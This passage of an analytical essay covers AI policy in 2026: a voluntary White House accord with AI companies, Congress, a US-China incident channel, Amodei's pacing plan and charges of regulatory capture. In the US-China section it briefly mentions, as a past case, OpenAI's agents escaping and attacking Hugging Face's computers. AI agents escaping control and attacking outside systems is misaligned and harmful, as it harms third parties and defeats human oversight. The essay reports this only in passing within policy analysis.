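On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. At about the same time, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

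The accord covers more of the industry than Amodei's first step, because it includes Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei says it encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. But it sets no limit on the pace of development, and a company that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. If an agreement on pace followed, the auditors could help enforce it. Until then, the accord affects how companies supervise themselves but hardly changes what they gain by racing.

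Congress may be more receptive. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Trump still opposes broad restrictions, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, so a law on pacing would probably pass only if many Republicans voted for it or the president changed his mind. A serious accident could bring about either, but companies would then get the law only after the kind of event it was meant to prevent.

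### China and the leading companies

An American slowdown would be harder to sustain if Chinese developers did not join it. If American companies produced two new generations of models a year and each waiting period delayed the next generation by its full 60 to 90 days, they would lose four to six months a year. Amodei estimates that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than 6 to 12 months, so even a 12-month lead would be gone in two to three years if China kept its present pace. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could continue other work while they waited. A lead that lasted several years might also leave enough time to negotiate.

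The United States and China took a first step in September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement described the arrangement only as a dialogue on AI.

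A channel for communicating about incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a company's agents escaped and attacked computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. The dialogue may also increase trust over time, but neither country promised to limit what it builds, and so far both have the same reasons to race as before.

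Amodei's plan also gives China a reason for distrust. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and in November he supported three bills meant to restrain China, including one on chip security. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* compared his proposal to a club whose members wrote the rules before announcing the guest list, and objected that a safety framework without China is not global.

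*China Daily* has an obvious interest in ending the controls, but the objection has some merit. A joint slowdown that began while the controls remained would help preserve the American lead, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly for a similar reason. Amodei could reply that American companies can slow down only because they have that lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to permit reasonable precautions, and thinks it is larger than Amodei does. The objection and the reply can both be right, in which case the controls make it easier for the United States to slow down but harder for it to reach an agreement with China.

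### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI law.

Others made similar charges against the pacing plan. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere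 is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has a commercial interest too.

The suspicion is most justified for the antitrust exemption. Companies that agree to release new products more slowly can save money and keep old products on sale longer, whether or not the new ones were dangerous. For some time, customers might not be able to tell a cartel from a sincere safety pact. If Congress granted an exemption, it could cover only agreements to limit training or self-improvement, require the companies to publish those agreements, and forbid any discussion of prices.

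The charge fits the proposed law less well. A company that wanted the law to protect it would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they comply with that law. The waiting period would also hold back the leading company most, since it has the best model to use in developing a successor.

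Anthropic's earlier framework also exempts small companies. According to The Decoder, the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The cost of compliance might still make it harder for a company just below those limits to catch the leaders, which would help incumbents somewhat, even if they didn't intend it.

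Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about anyone with enough power to stop everybody else. Clear legal procedures, which Amodei asks for, and appeals to a court would reduce the danger, but they would also give a determined developer more ways to delay a regulator.

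The companies' essays can't establish their motives, because a sincere developer and one that only wanted to keep out competitors might publish the same text. The companies' lobbying in 2027 should be better evidence. A company that mainly wanted to keep out competitors would work hardest for the antitrust exemption, while one that wanted to slow the race would also press Congress to let regulators block its own models.
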